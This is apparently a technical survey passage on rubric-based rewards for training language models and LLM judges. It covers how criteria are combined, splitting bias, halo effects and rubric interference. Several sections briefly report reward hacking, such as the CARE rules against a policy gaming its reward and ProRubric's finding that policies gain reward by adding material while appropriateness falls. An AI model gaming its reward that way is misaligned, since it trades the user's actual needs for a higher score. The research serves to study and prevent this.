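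But GRPO also uses the distances between scores. In a group with one response of each kind, the average value is 4.25, so working code without tests is slightly below average and the update should make it less likely. Under the weighted sum, the average score is only 3.5, so the same response is above average and the update makes it more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which side of the average a response is on. Preferential independence doesn't prevent this error, because it concerns only the order of the options.

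### Dependence in existing rubrics

Some instructions for writing rubrics ask for criteria whose value depends on other criteria. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, count a response as invalid if it lacks an essential element.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) annotated the links between criteria in HealthBench's 5,000 physician-written rubrics. A *prerequisite* link means that credit for one criterion assumes another is met, as when credit for using evidence assumes that the facts are right. An *activation* link means that a criterion applies only in some circumstances. For instance, a penalty for leaving out a caveat about medical uncertainty applies only if the response gives clinical advice. The researchers found at least one link in 91.84% of the rubrics, and the average rubric had almost as many links (10.92) as criteria (11.48). Two annotators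 checked a sample of 180 links from HealthBench and two other benchmarks and found 91.7% of them valid, but they didn't look for links that the procedure had missed.

A link between criteria may reduce the value of one without changing any ranking, in which case it doesn't violate preferential independence. Finding out whether a link does violate it would require asking people which combinations of verdicts they prefer, which Lv and colleagues didn't do.

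Pan and colleagues fitted weights to each rater's comparisons, of which there were at most eight. No set of weights fitted the answers of 4 of the 80 raters. This is a weak test of whether the value of one criterion depends on another, because so few comparisons on three criteria seldom produce a contradiction, and a single careless answer can cause one.

Neither study tested independence in rubrics that a judge had written for itself. To test it directly, a researcher could take a self-written rubric and describe to the judge two responses that differ on two criteria, such as tests and explanation, but have the same verdict on a third. If changing that shared verdict for both responses flips the judge's preference, the rubric violates independence. Without such a test, the claim that self-written rubrics often violate independence is only a suspicion. A weighted sum can't represent these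 violations, because changing a shared verdict changes both scores by the same amount.

### Conditional criteria

The most direct fix is to write the condition into the criterion. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points if the code runs, another 3 if it runs and has tests, and 2 for an explanation. Working code then scores 8 with tests and 7 with an explanation. Code that doesn't run scores 0 with tests and 2 with an explanation, as the user wants. The tone problem needs two criteria, a reward for answers that are correct and confident and a penalty for answers that are wrong and confident.

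Conditional criteria need careful wording. Code that doesn't run meets the criterion "if the code runs, it has tests" even if it has no tests, but it fails "the code runs and has tests". Conditional criteria also make the judge check several things for one verdict, and their number grows quickly, since seven criteria form 21 pairs.

Lv and colleagues tested this repair in training. They added the conditions to the criteria of HealthBench and of two benchmarks for writing and legal reasoning, then trained two small models with an ordinary weighted sum. The average score was 66.5 with the original wording and 70.2 with the conditions added.

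### Merged criteria

A developer can also merge dependent criteria so that a response gets credit only if it meets all of them. *ProRubric*, the method introduced in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. If *q*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the response complies with criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the verdict on group *k* is

$$\tilde s_k=\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i$$

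and the group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. The score is still a weighted sum, but of groups. If the merge-function rubric puts working code and tests in one group and explanation and layout in another, Response A scores 8/12 and Response B 4/12. A's lead grows from one point to four.

Merging criteria also changes how much improving one of them raises the score. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, a small increase in one probability raises the expected score in proportion to the product of the other probabilities in the group. Adding tests therefore gains almost the full weight of the group when the code nearly always runs, but practically nothing when it almost never runs.

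Bundling criteria removes partial credit. In this example, working code without tests scores the same as code that doesn't work. Aich and colleagues list bundled criteria as a fault because they prevent consistent partial credit. Coarse scores can also remove the training signal. When ProRubric's developers merged all the criteria into one, about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses received identical rewards, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same.

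### Vetoes and gates

A veto keeps the criteria separate but lets one failure cancel the rest of the score. In *CARE* (2026), a method that adds rules against ways in which a policy games its reward, the weighted score *r* is multiplied by the verdicts on those rules:

$$r_{\text{veto}}=r\prod_{j}s_j$$

Each *s* is 1 if the response obeys a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so one violation reduces the reward to zero. *CARE* cites Huang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) among earlier methods in which veto-style rewards had proved effective.

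*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the criteria after seeing the image, the question and a reference answer, and a large Qwen model judged the responses against them. Half of the reward is for the final answer and half for the rubric. If the judge confirms that a response made a mistake the rubric lists as a pitfall, the response loses both halves. A technical failure by the judge doesn't trigger the veto.

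The veto doesn't cover the essential criteria, although the instructions to Gemini call these "the validity floor of the response". Meeting an essential criterion only adds points, so a response that fails one can still earn partial credit. Adding the rubric to a reward based only on the answer raised the average of four test scores from 66.25 to 67.74, and crediting each criterion to the relevant part of the response raised it to 68.04. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the veto.

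Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply the gate to the essential criteria. The criteria came from several frontier models, whose proposals were then merged. The reward is zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise it is the weighted sum, so the other criteria count only if the response passes the gate. The policy did better than one trained only by checking its final answers, averaging 77.7 against 76.4 on one set of training data, but the two methods also differed in much besides the gate. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the rubric writer itself labels each criterion as either a hard rule, whose violation makes the response unacceptable, or a principle that a response can satisfy to a degree. The label determines how the criterion is scored and prioritised.

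A developer can put working code first without using a veto. Pan and colleagues say that strict priorities need rules beyond their additive model, but a large enough weight will do when verdicts are pass/fail. In the merge-function rubric, working code worth 8 points outweighs the other three criteria, which total 7. A veto goes further by making the other criteria worthless after a failure. In the tone example, a veto on wrong answers stops the reward for confident mistakes, but it gives both confident and hesitant mistakes a zero, although the hesitant ones are better.

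Gates also make errors more serious, because a single wrong verdict can remove the whole reward. Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that brittle gates tend to become simpler in systems whose rubrics evolve during training.

Lv and colleagues therefore use soft gates, in a method called GEAR. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the judge's score for criterion *i*, the adjusted score is

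$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

where the product covers the criteria that *i* depends on, and λ is the share of the credit that remains if one of them fails. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. Suppose tests have a weight of 4 and a strong dependence on working code, and an explanation has a weight of 3 and no links. When the code runs, tests earn 4 points and the explanation 3. When it doesn't, tests earn 0.8 and the explanation still earns 3, so GEAR reproduces both of the user's preferences. It can't make the value of confidence change sign, however, because a failed prerequisite can only shrink a criterion's contribution.

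### Changing only how the verdicts are combined

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and Lv and colleagues each compared policies trained on the same criteria combined in different ways. ProRubric's developers took their medical criteria from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics, and trained Qwen3-4B. They measured coverage by the policy's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, and appropriateness by its score on physicians' criteria not used in training. One of the physicians' criteria, for example, is whether a response states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

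| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |

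Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. Changing the weights recovered none of it, which suggests that the loss comes from adding up separate verdicts, though this was only one alternative set of weights and a better set may exist. Partial credit and a single overall score both worked about as well as all-or-nothing groups, so the results don't show that all-or-nothing groups are the right formula. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause naming a failure that voids it. In science, grouping the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. None of the rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to the level of the untrained model. Points from different groups still add up, so the policy can still gain reward by adding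 material.

Hard gates did worse than a plain sum in the experiments of Lv and colleagues. These are the average scores of the two policies on the three benchmarks:

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gates | Soft gates (GEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The choice of links mattered. On HealthBench, soft gates scored 62.9, but only 55.8 when their links were randomly rearranged, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. Lv and colleagues attribute hard gates' poor results to noisy verdicts. In cases where human labels showed that the prerequisite was met, hard gates kept only 23% of the credit due, compared with 65% for GEAR.

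This may also explain why grouping helped in one study and hard gates hurt in the other. ProRubric's judge reads a whole group and gives one verdict, while a hard gate takes separate verdicts and lets an error in one cancel the others. The studies also used different judges, models and measures, so other explanations are possible. GEAR averaged 73.3 against 70.2 for the conditional wording, which is consistent with a benefit from keeping the verdicts separate and handling the dependence in the formula.

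### Multiplicative models

Keeney and Raiffa also describe a multiplicative model,

$$1+KV=\prod_{i}(1+Kk_iv_i)$$

in which *k*<sub>i</sub> is the value of a pass on criterion *i* alone and the constant *K* describes how the criteria interact. Take the example in which working code with tests is worth 10, code alone 4, and tests alone 3. With values of 0.4 and 0.3 for the separate passes and a *K* of 2.5, passing both is worth

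$$0.4+0.3+2.5\times0.4\times0.3=1$$

so the model reproduces all four values on a scale from 0 to 1.

The multiplicative model can't solve the tests or the tone problem, though. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so when every factor is positive, the model ranks responses exactly as some weighted sum would and corrects only the distances between their scores. The single constant *K* also requires that the criteria either all reinforce one another or all partly substitute for one another. A veto can produce a ranking that no weighted sum would, because it multiplies the score by zero, and zero has no logarithm.

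### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, is more flexible. It gives a value μ to every set of criteria, not just to each criterion, with the full set worth 1. For two criteria whose scores satisfy *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>2</sub>, the total is

$$C=x_1\,\mu(\{1,2\})+(x_2-x_1)\,\mu(\{2\})$$

The formula multiplies the lower score, which the response reaches on both criteria, by the value of the pair. It multiplies the rest of the higher score, which the response reaches on only one criterion, by that criterion's own value.

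Suppose correctness alone is worth 0.4, clarity alone 0.3, and both together 1. If a response scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for clarity, the 0.5 it reaches on both criteria is multiplied by 1, and the extra 0.4 for correctness is multiplied by 0.4. Its total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.66. A response that scores 0.7 on both gets 0.70 and ranks higher. A weighted sum that keeps the 4 to 3 ratio between correctness and clarity gives the two responses 0.73 and 0.70, so the first ranks higher.

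With pass/fail verdicts, the integral is the value μ assigns to the set of criteria the response passes. This handles the tests example because μ can be higher for code with tests than for code with an explanation, but lower for tests alone than for an explanation alone. In the standard version, passing another criterion can't lower the total, so the integral can't penalise confidence in wrong answers unless someone rewords the criterion.

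The main drawback of the Choquet integral is the number of values it requires. Seven criteria have 128 subsets, and fixing the empty set at 0 and the full set at 1 leaves 126 values to specify. Allowing interactions only between pairs reduces this to 27. Judges already have trouble with seven weights, so specifying all 126 values is hardly practical for a rubric that a model writes anew for every prompt.

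### When a sum is close enough

Additive models often approximate non-additive preferences well. When passing a criterion is never worse than failing it, the individual weights capture much of an interaction. For the earlier values of 10, 4, 3 and 0, weights of 5.5 for working code and 4.5 for tests, with 0.75 subtracted from the total, give predictions within 0.75 points. If the four combinations are equally common, this sum explains 96% of the variation in value. Simple sums also need fewer judgments and cope better with noisy ones. Lv and colleagues, for example, found that hard gates did worse than no gates.

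*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that training with the weighted sum reduced appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but increased it by 16.0 in writing. The reason writing improved is still unknown.

But a good average fit can hide a serious failure. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 if confident and 8 if hesitant, while a wrong answer is worth 0 if confident and 2 if hesitant. When the four kinds are equally common, the best-fitting weighted sum gives correctness a weight of 8 and tone a weight of 0, and it explains 94% of the variation. Among the wrong answers, it explains none of the variation, because it gives them all the same score. A judge that adds even a small reward for confidence will rank every confident mistake above every hesitant one, when it should do the opposite.

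## Counting the same quality more than once

In the merge-function rubric, the criterion "Explains the approach" has a weight of 3. Suppose the judge replaces it with three criteria, "Describes how the function merges the lists", "Walks the reader through the main steps" and "Makes the method understandable", and gives each a weight of 3. Response A, which has working code but no explanation, fails all three, so its score falls from 8/12 to 8/18. Response B, whose code doesn't run, passes all three, so its score rises from 7/12 to 13/18. B now wins, although neither response has changed and the judge's verdict on each criterion is correct.

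The explanation's share of the total weight has risen from 25% to 50%, while the share of working code has dropped from 42% to 28%. With only two explanation criteria, B would still have come out ahead, by 10 points to 8. But if the judge had given each of the three new criteria 1 point, both scores would have stayed the same, because splitting a criterion is harmless as long as the weights of the parts add up to the original weight.

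Developers often want narrow criteria because they allow partial credit. But a model that splits a broad criterion into narrower ones must also divide the original weight among them, which people often fail to do.

### Splitting bias

MCDA analysts often arrange criteria in a value tree, with broad objectives at the top and more specific attributes below. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether dividing an objective into more attributes changes the weight people give it. Each tree had three objectives and three to six attributes specifying them. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree, an effect researchers now call splitting bias. It appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker when the weights came from people's overall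 judgments than when people weighted the attributes directly.

In an example from Pöyhönen, a group that weighted two objectives directly gave them average weights of 0.47 and 0.53. When the group instead weighted two attributes of the first objective and four of the second, the totals were 0.36 and 0.64, a shift of 0.11 toward the objective with more attributes.

Weber and colleagues suggest that attributes come to mind more easily when someone has spelled them out. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) point out in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* that range neglect may also contribute. A criterion on the main steps covers only part of the change from no explanation to a full one, so it should get less weight. Someone who weights it by its topic gives it about as much weight as the whole explanation.

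Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, looked for the bias in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system, and tried to remove it through instruction and training. Most of the university students avoided it, but for nearly all the local residents, the total weight grew in proportion to the number of sub-attributes. Marttunen and colleagues report that some students had treated the task as a calculation exercise, so the residents may be a better guide to how people usually answer.

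### Even shares and rank orders

We would expect proportional growth if people gave every attribute the same weight and never adjusted it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) propose that people start from equal weights and adjust them towards their real preferences, but not far enough. They asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, once all together and once branch by branch. The results supported their account.

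In its simplest form, the idea says that an objective with *m* of the *n* attributes gets the weight

$$w_{\text{stated}}=a\,\frac{m}{n}+(1-a)\,w_{\text{true}}$$

where *a* is the pull of the equal shares. If the explanation really deserves 25% of the weight and *a* is 0.5, it gets 25% as one criterion of four, but 37.5% as three criteria of six. Pöyhönen's averages fit an *a* of 0.66, which means that the group moved only a third of the way from equal shares to its real preferences.

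But that figure may describe hardly anyone in the group. One member gave the more detailed objective a weight of 0.77 when it was judged as a whole and 0.79 when it was split into parts, which fits an *a* of only 0.12. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn against using group averages to draw conclusions about individuals, partly because averages tend towards even weights. People who answered at random would, on average, give an objective half the weight when it is one of two objectives and two thirds when it has four of the six attributes, even if none of them favoured detail. A shift in the average shows that some people's weights changed, but not how many people's or by how much.

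A later experiment that looked at individuals found that dividing an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*). Pöyhönen again attributes this to people's habit of using numbers mainly to rank. The weighting method SMARTER shows how that can happen, because it uses only the ranking. It gives two criteria weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and three criteria 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Suppose speed is worth 0.6 to someone and clarity 0.4. If an analyst splits speed into two halves worth 0.3 each, clarity ranks first and speed's total weight falls from 0.75 to 0.39. If the analyst splits clarity in half instead, its total rises from 0.25 to 0.39. Both totals change even though the person's preferences stay consistent.

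There is also some evidence against a general tendency towards equal weights. In Weber and colleagues' experiment, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grew with the number of attributes. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 environmental and energy decisions and found no sign that people tended to weight the main objectives equally. These decisions hardly test splitting bias itself, because people usually weighted the main objectives first and then divided each weight among the attributes under it. Only one article reports that people weighted all the attributes at once.

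*Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* reports an experiment in which 146 students chose a means of transport, and the pull towards equal weights was weaker with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) than with swing weighting.

### What splitting does to a judge's weights

A judge that weights its criteria equally can't correct for splitting one quality into several criteria, and a rating scale limits how well any other judge can. On a scale from 1 to 5, splitting a layout criterion already rated 1 raises the total weight of layout, because each part must also be rated at least 1. Extra criteria also reduce the largest share of the weight that any one criterion can have. With *n* criteria, that share is 5/(5 + *n* − 1), reached when one criterion is rated 5 and the rest are rated 1. Working code can therefore have up to 63% of the weight in a rubric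 with four criteria, but only 36% in one with ten. For AHP's scale from 1 to 9, Marttunen and colleagues cite maximum weights of 0.75 with four objectives and 0.50 with ten.

Comparing criteria in pairs doesn't prevent double counting either. Suppose Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting compares the six criteria, and the weighting model gives each explanation criterion the same results as the original one, which lost to working code, tied with tests and beat layout. With the same ratio of 3 for every win, working code gets a weight of 0.37, tests and the three explanation criteria get 0.14 each, and layout gets 0.06. B then wins by 0.63 to 0.51, whereas A won by 0.70 to 0.51 before the split.

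Researchers could test whether the weighting model gives a criterion's parts the same total weight as the whole, much as Weber and colleagues tested people. They would ask the model to weight a rubric that contains "Explains the approach", then replace that criterion with its parts, ask again in a new conversation, and compare the parts' combined weight with the original weight. The parts would have to cover exactly what the whole covers, since a part that adds a requirement deserves extra weight. The researchers would also need to repeat each request and report the results for each prompt separately, because an average over many prompts could mislead them just as group averages do. Without such a test, splitting bias in the weights that judges choose is only suspected.

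### Why verdicts go together

Two criteria can get the same verdict on most responses without being redundant. A high correlation, such as those above 0.93 that Feuer and colleagues found between judges' scores, can have other causes.

| Cause | Example | Effect on the weighted sum | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant criteria | "Explains the approach" and "Makes the method understandable" | One quality counts twice | Imagine a response that passes only one of them, and ask whether passing the other too would add anything |
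| Qualities that occur together | Careful programmers write both working code and tests | None, if each quality is worth its weight | Have a program or a different person check each criterion, and see whether the correlation remains |
| Halo | A clear explanation leads the judge to pass code that doesn't run | Several verdicts err in the same direction | Change one quality of a response and see whether the verdicts on the others change |

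In MCDA, only redundancy counts as double counting. It depends on what the criteria mean and what the user wants, so a developer can look for it before there are any responses. Two criteria are redundant if no response could pass one and fail the other, or if such a response is possible but the user doesn't care about the difference. For example, a 100-word limit and a ban on introductions may both serve a user who only wants to save reading time. A 90-word answer with an introduction meets the limit and fails the ban, but removing the introduction may barely help this user. Verdicts on redundant criteria like these needn't correlate strongly, so a developer who looks only at correlations could miss the overlap.

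Conversely, criteria can correlate strongly without being redundant. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 45 have both working code and tests, 45 have neither, and 10 have just one of the two. The verdicts correlate at 0.8, but working code and tests are different qualities, and a user who values both should give a response credit for both. The correlation also depends on which responses are judged. It disappears if a different model adds tests to everything it writes, working or not, whereas two criteria with the same meaning are redundant for any set of responses.

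A second AI judge is a poor choice for checking whether a correlation is real, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev was wrong with high confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

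Halo is an error in the verdicts. If B's clear explanation leads the judge to pass its code, B scores 12/12 under the original rubric. To test for halo, a developer could tidy A's layout without changing what the code does, and see whether the verdict on working code changes. Judging the unchanged response repeatedly would show how much of any difference is random.

Changing the weights removes double counting but not necessarily halo. Suppose a judge rates criteria on a scale, and its general impression *g* shifts every rating by the same amount, *hg*. If *q* is the correct rating and the weights add up to one, the score is

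$$S=\sum_k w_k(q_k+hg)=\sum_k w_kq_k+hg$$

so the impression adds *hg* whatever the weights are. Reweighting helps only if the impression affects some criteria more than others.

Decision analysts see the same problem when people do the scoring. Morton and Fasolo describe studies in which scores on separate criteria correlated too strongly, apparently because people first decided whether an option was good or bad and then scored everything accordingly. When one criterion is desirable and the other undesirable, the correlation is negative. If a rubric includes penalties, a judge with a good impression of a response might therefore award too many points and overlook mistakes. Morton and Fasolo hoped that breaking a decision into criteria would reduce the effect, but they knew of no evidence that it did.

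### Halo in essay scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in 12 judges, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. The judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's secondary-school exam, on its five official competencies. People wrote the criteria, and each judge gave all five scores in one call.

Good writers tend to do well on every competency, so the raw scores correlate even without halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a Rasch model, which predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge gives one essay more than predicted on all five competencies and another essay less on all five, the judge's residuals rise and fall together. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals on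 different competencies.

Residual halo averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Agreement with human scores doesn't reveal these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite correlated almost equally well with the human totals, at 0.51 and 0.50, but their residual halo was 0.15 and 0.49, respectively.

If the residuals are errors of equal size, such correlations make a total less reliable. The error in the average of *k* scores, relative to the error in one score, is

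$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. Averaging five scores reduces the error to 45% of its original size if the errors are independent, but only to 64% if they correlate at 0.264. With a correlation of 0.49, it is still 77%.

It is unclear whether judges show more halo than people. The planned comparison was with trained raters, whose residual halo was between 0 and 0.07 on one of two sets of English essays and 0.26 on the other. Judges seemed to be at or above that range, but their figures came from different essays, written in another language and graded on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had judges grade the same English essays as the raters and fitted one model to all the scores.

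| Essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In this comparison, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. The human figures also rose sharply, although the same raters had given the same scores, because the Rasch model now included the judges. Residual halo therefore can't be compared between studies that use different essays, criteria or models. Sunkavalli considers the question open and points out that this second comparison took place only after the first result was known.

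Residual halo may also include real similarities between the competencies that the Rasch model doesn't capture. Scoring the same essays with a different procedure gives clearer evidence, because their real qualities stay the same. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. About half of the residual halo therefore seems to have come from scoring the competencies together. The rest could reflect real similarities, or an impression that the judge forms whenever it reads the whole essay.

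### Rubric interference

Grading criteria together can also change a verdict for reasons that have nothing to do with a general impression. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines rubric interference as a change in the verdict on one criterion when the other criteria in the prompt change. The response stays the same, and so does the wording of the criterion. The researchers test for interference in four ways:

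- They compare the verdict on a criterion alone with the verdict when the judge sees the full list.
- They compare a shorter list with a longer one that contains it.
- They change the order of the criteria.
- They add criteria from unrelated conversations.

They compared one criterion with the full list on three datasets that already had criteria: HealthBench; ResearchQA, which contains scientific questions; and FLASK, which applies the same three criteria to general instructions. HealthBench verdicts are pass or fail, and the other two use five-point scales. For each dataset, the table gives the share of individual verdicts that stayed the same and the share of responses for which every verdict stayed the same.

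| Judge | HealthBench, verdicts | HealthBench, responses | ResearchQA, verdicts | ResearchQA, responses | FLASK, verdicts | FLASK, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 8% | 71% | 12% | 61% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 22% | 77% | 22% | 72% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 34% | 77% | 23% | 72% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 36% | 72% | 25% | 70% | 41% |

Random variation explains little of this, since every judge agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when it repeated an evaluation with a different random seed. Larger Qwen models were more consistent on HealthBench's pass/fail criteria, but not on the five-point scales. Small rates of change compound over a long rubric. If each of ten independent verdicts has an 89% chance of staying the same, all ten would stay the same for only about 31% of responses.

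These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show that grading criteria together makes verdicts more alike, as a halo effect would. They do suggest that when a judge splits one explanation criterion into three and grades the whole rubric at once, its verdict on whether the code runs may also change.

The same researchers trained judges to resist interference using a method called SARA. The judge grades the full list, and a slowly updated copy of the judge reviews the analysis of each criterion while seeing only that criterion. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards those of the copy. For Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, the share of unchanged verdicts rose from 77% to 91%, and the share of responses on which no verdict changed rose from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench. SARA uses the verdict on each criterion alone as the standard, so a judge that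 gets a criterion wrong in isolation learns to repeat the mistake when it sees the full list.

### One criterion at a time or all together

Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents rubric interference, because the judge never sees the other criteria. In Sunkavalli's test, separate calls also reduced the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch note that using separate calls multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but increases the cost by much less.

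The gain in accuracy is less certain. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade material from seven benchmarks both ways, using criteria people had fixed in advance, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Either way, the main conclusions were that cheap classifiers could often replace the language models and that the two kinds of judge tended to make the same errors. On every set of graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When they graded learners' essays one criterion at a time, for instance, their agreement was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the labels, where 1 is perfect.

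This is consistent with the high rates of interference, because verdicts can change in both directions and leave average accuracy about the same. The interference study also used smaller and older models.

Grading each criterion in a separate call can't fix redundancy, however. If the judge separately grades "Describes how the function merges the lists", "Walks the reader through the main steps" and "Makes the method understandable", B correctly passes all three and still beats A by 13 points to 8. A judge that sees the whole rubric could notice the overlap, but that wouldn't change the score as long as the judge returns one verdict per criterion and a formula adds them up.

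## Correcting the weights of correlated criteria

A developer can stop overlapping criteria from counting too much by deleting some of them or reducing their weights. Deletion requires someone to decide which criteria mean the same thing. Reweighting needs only a table of verdicts, because a formula can give less weight to criteria that responses tend to pass or fail together. This is convenient when a model writes a new rubric for every prompt, but the formula doesn't account for what the criteria are about.

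### Deleting redundant criteria

To check whether a criterion is redundant, Aich and colleagues suggest asking whether removing it would change anything besides how the points are divided. "The code compiles" and "The code passes its tests" aren't redundant by this standard, even though the second depends on the first, because code can compile and still fail its tests.

In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a model writes criteria in several roles and the program deletes only exact copies. The developers keep similar criteria because a model that merged them might introduce its own biases, and because a point that several roles raise independently may be important. But this makes a criterion's weight depend on wording. If three roles ask for a clear explanation, the criterion counts three times when they word it differently but only once when they use the same words.

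The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) temporarily removes randomly chosen criteria during training to keep the policy from overfitting to the rubric. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has an independent 30% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 2.7% of the time. The method therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a whole. The requirement then disappears 30% of the time, but it still counts three times whenever the group is kept.

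*CDRRM* (2026) offers evidence that many criteria are dispensable. Most of the rubrics used to train its reward model had at least seven criteria. Removing one to three at random from each rubric and retraining the model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42%. The paper attributes this to redundancy, but distinct criteria that rarely decide a comparison would produce the same result.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

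Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, combine deletion with reweighting. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), builds a rubric for one prompt in four steps:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones that should separate the responses better.
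3. Filters discard unsuitable proposals. A model checks whether a new criterion contradicts an existing one or shares at least 70% of its meaning. A further filter discards criteria that favour the small model Llama-3-8B over GPT-4o.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. A formula then sets the weights.

On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, this took the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

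The method splits criteria that don't separate the sample responses, but a later response may still fail them. For the prompt "Write me an essay about monkeys", the initial rubric required continuous prose with an introduction, a body and a conclusion. None of the 33 criteria in the final rubric requires continuous prose or that structure.

The filters also miss some duplicates. Two of the 33 criteria cover the role of monkeys in biodiversity "through their interactions with other species", in almost the same words. The weights therefore have to account for any remaining overlap.

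### An error bound for weighted votes

To choose weights, Shen and colleagues treat each criterion as a voter on which of two responses is better. Let *Y* be +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is. The vote of criterion *k* is then a signal plus noise:

$$\hat Y_k=\mu_kY+Z_k$$

Their error bound rests on four assumptions:

- Every criterion points the right way on average, so every μ is positive. A criterion that is right 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time has a μ of 0.6.
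- The signal is equally strong whichever response is better.
- The noise averages zero, and no two criteria have perfectly correlated noise. This rules out exact duplicates.
- Large deviations are rare. The noise is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

The judge picks the wrong response when the weighted noise *N* outweighs the weighted signal. The signal is *w*·μ, the sum of each weight times its μ. The noise has variance *V* = *w*<sup>T</sup>Σ*w*, where Σ is the matrix of the noise variances and covariances. For any positive λ,

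$$\Pr(N\le -a)\le e^{-\lambda a}\,E\left[e^{-\lambda N}\right]\le e^{\lambda^2V/2-\lambda a}$$

The left-hand step is Markov's inequality, and the right-hand step uses the assumption about tails. The last expression is smallest when λ = *a*/*V*. Substituting this value, and *w*·μ for *a*, gives

$$\Pr(\text{error})\le\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w\cdot\mu)^2}{w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w}\right)$$

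If the noise varies more when one of the two responses is better, the bound uses the larger variance.

The assumption about tails is a strong one. A criterion that is right 99% of the time has a μ of 0.98 and a noise variance of about 0.04. The formula then puts its error rate below 1 in 100,000, but the true rate is 1 in 100. For the formula to be accurate on votes this lopsided, Σ would have to contain values larger than the ordinary variances. The ratio is therefore better for comparing weights than for predicting error rates.

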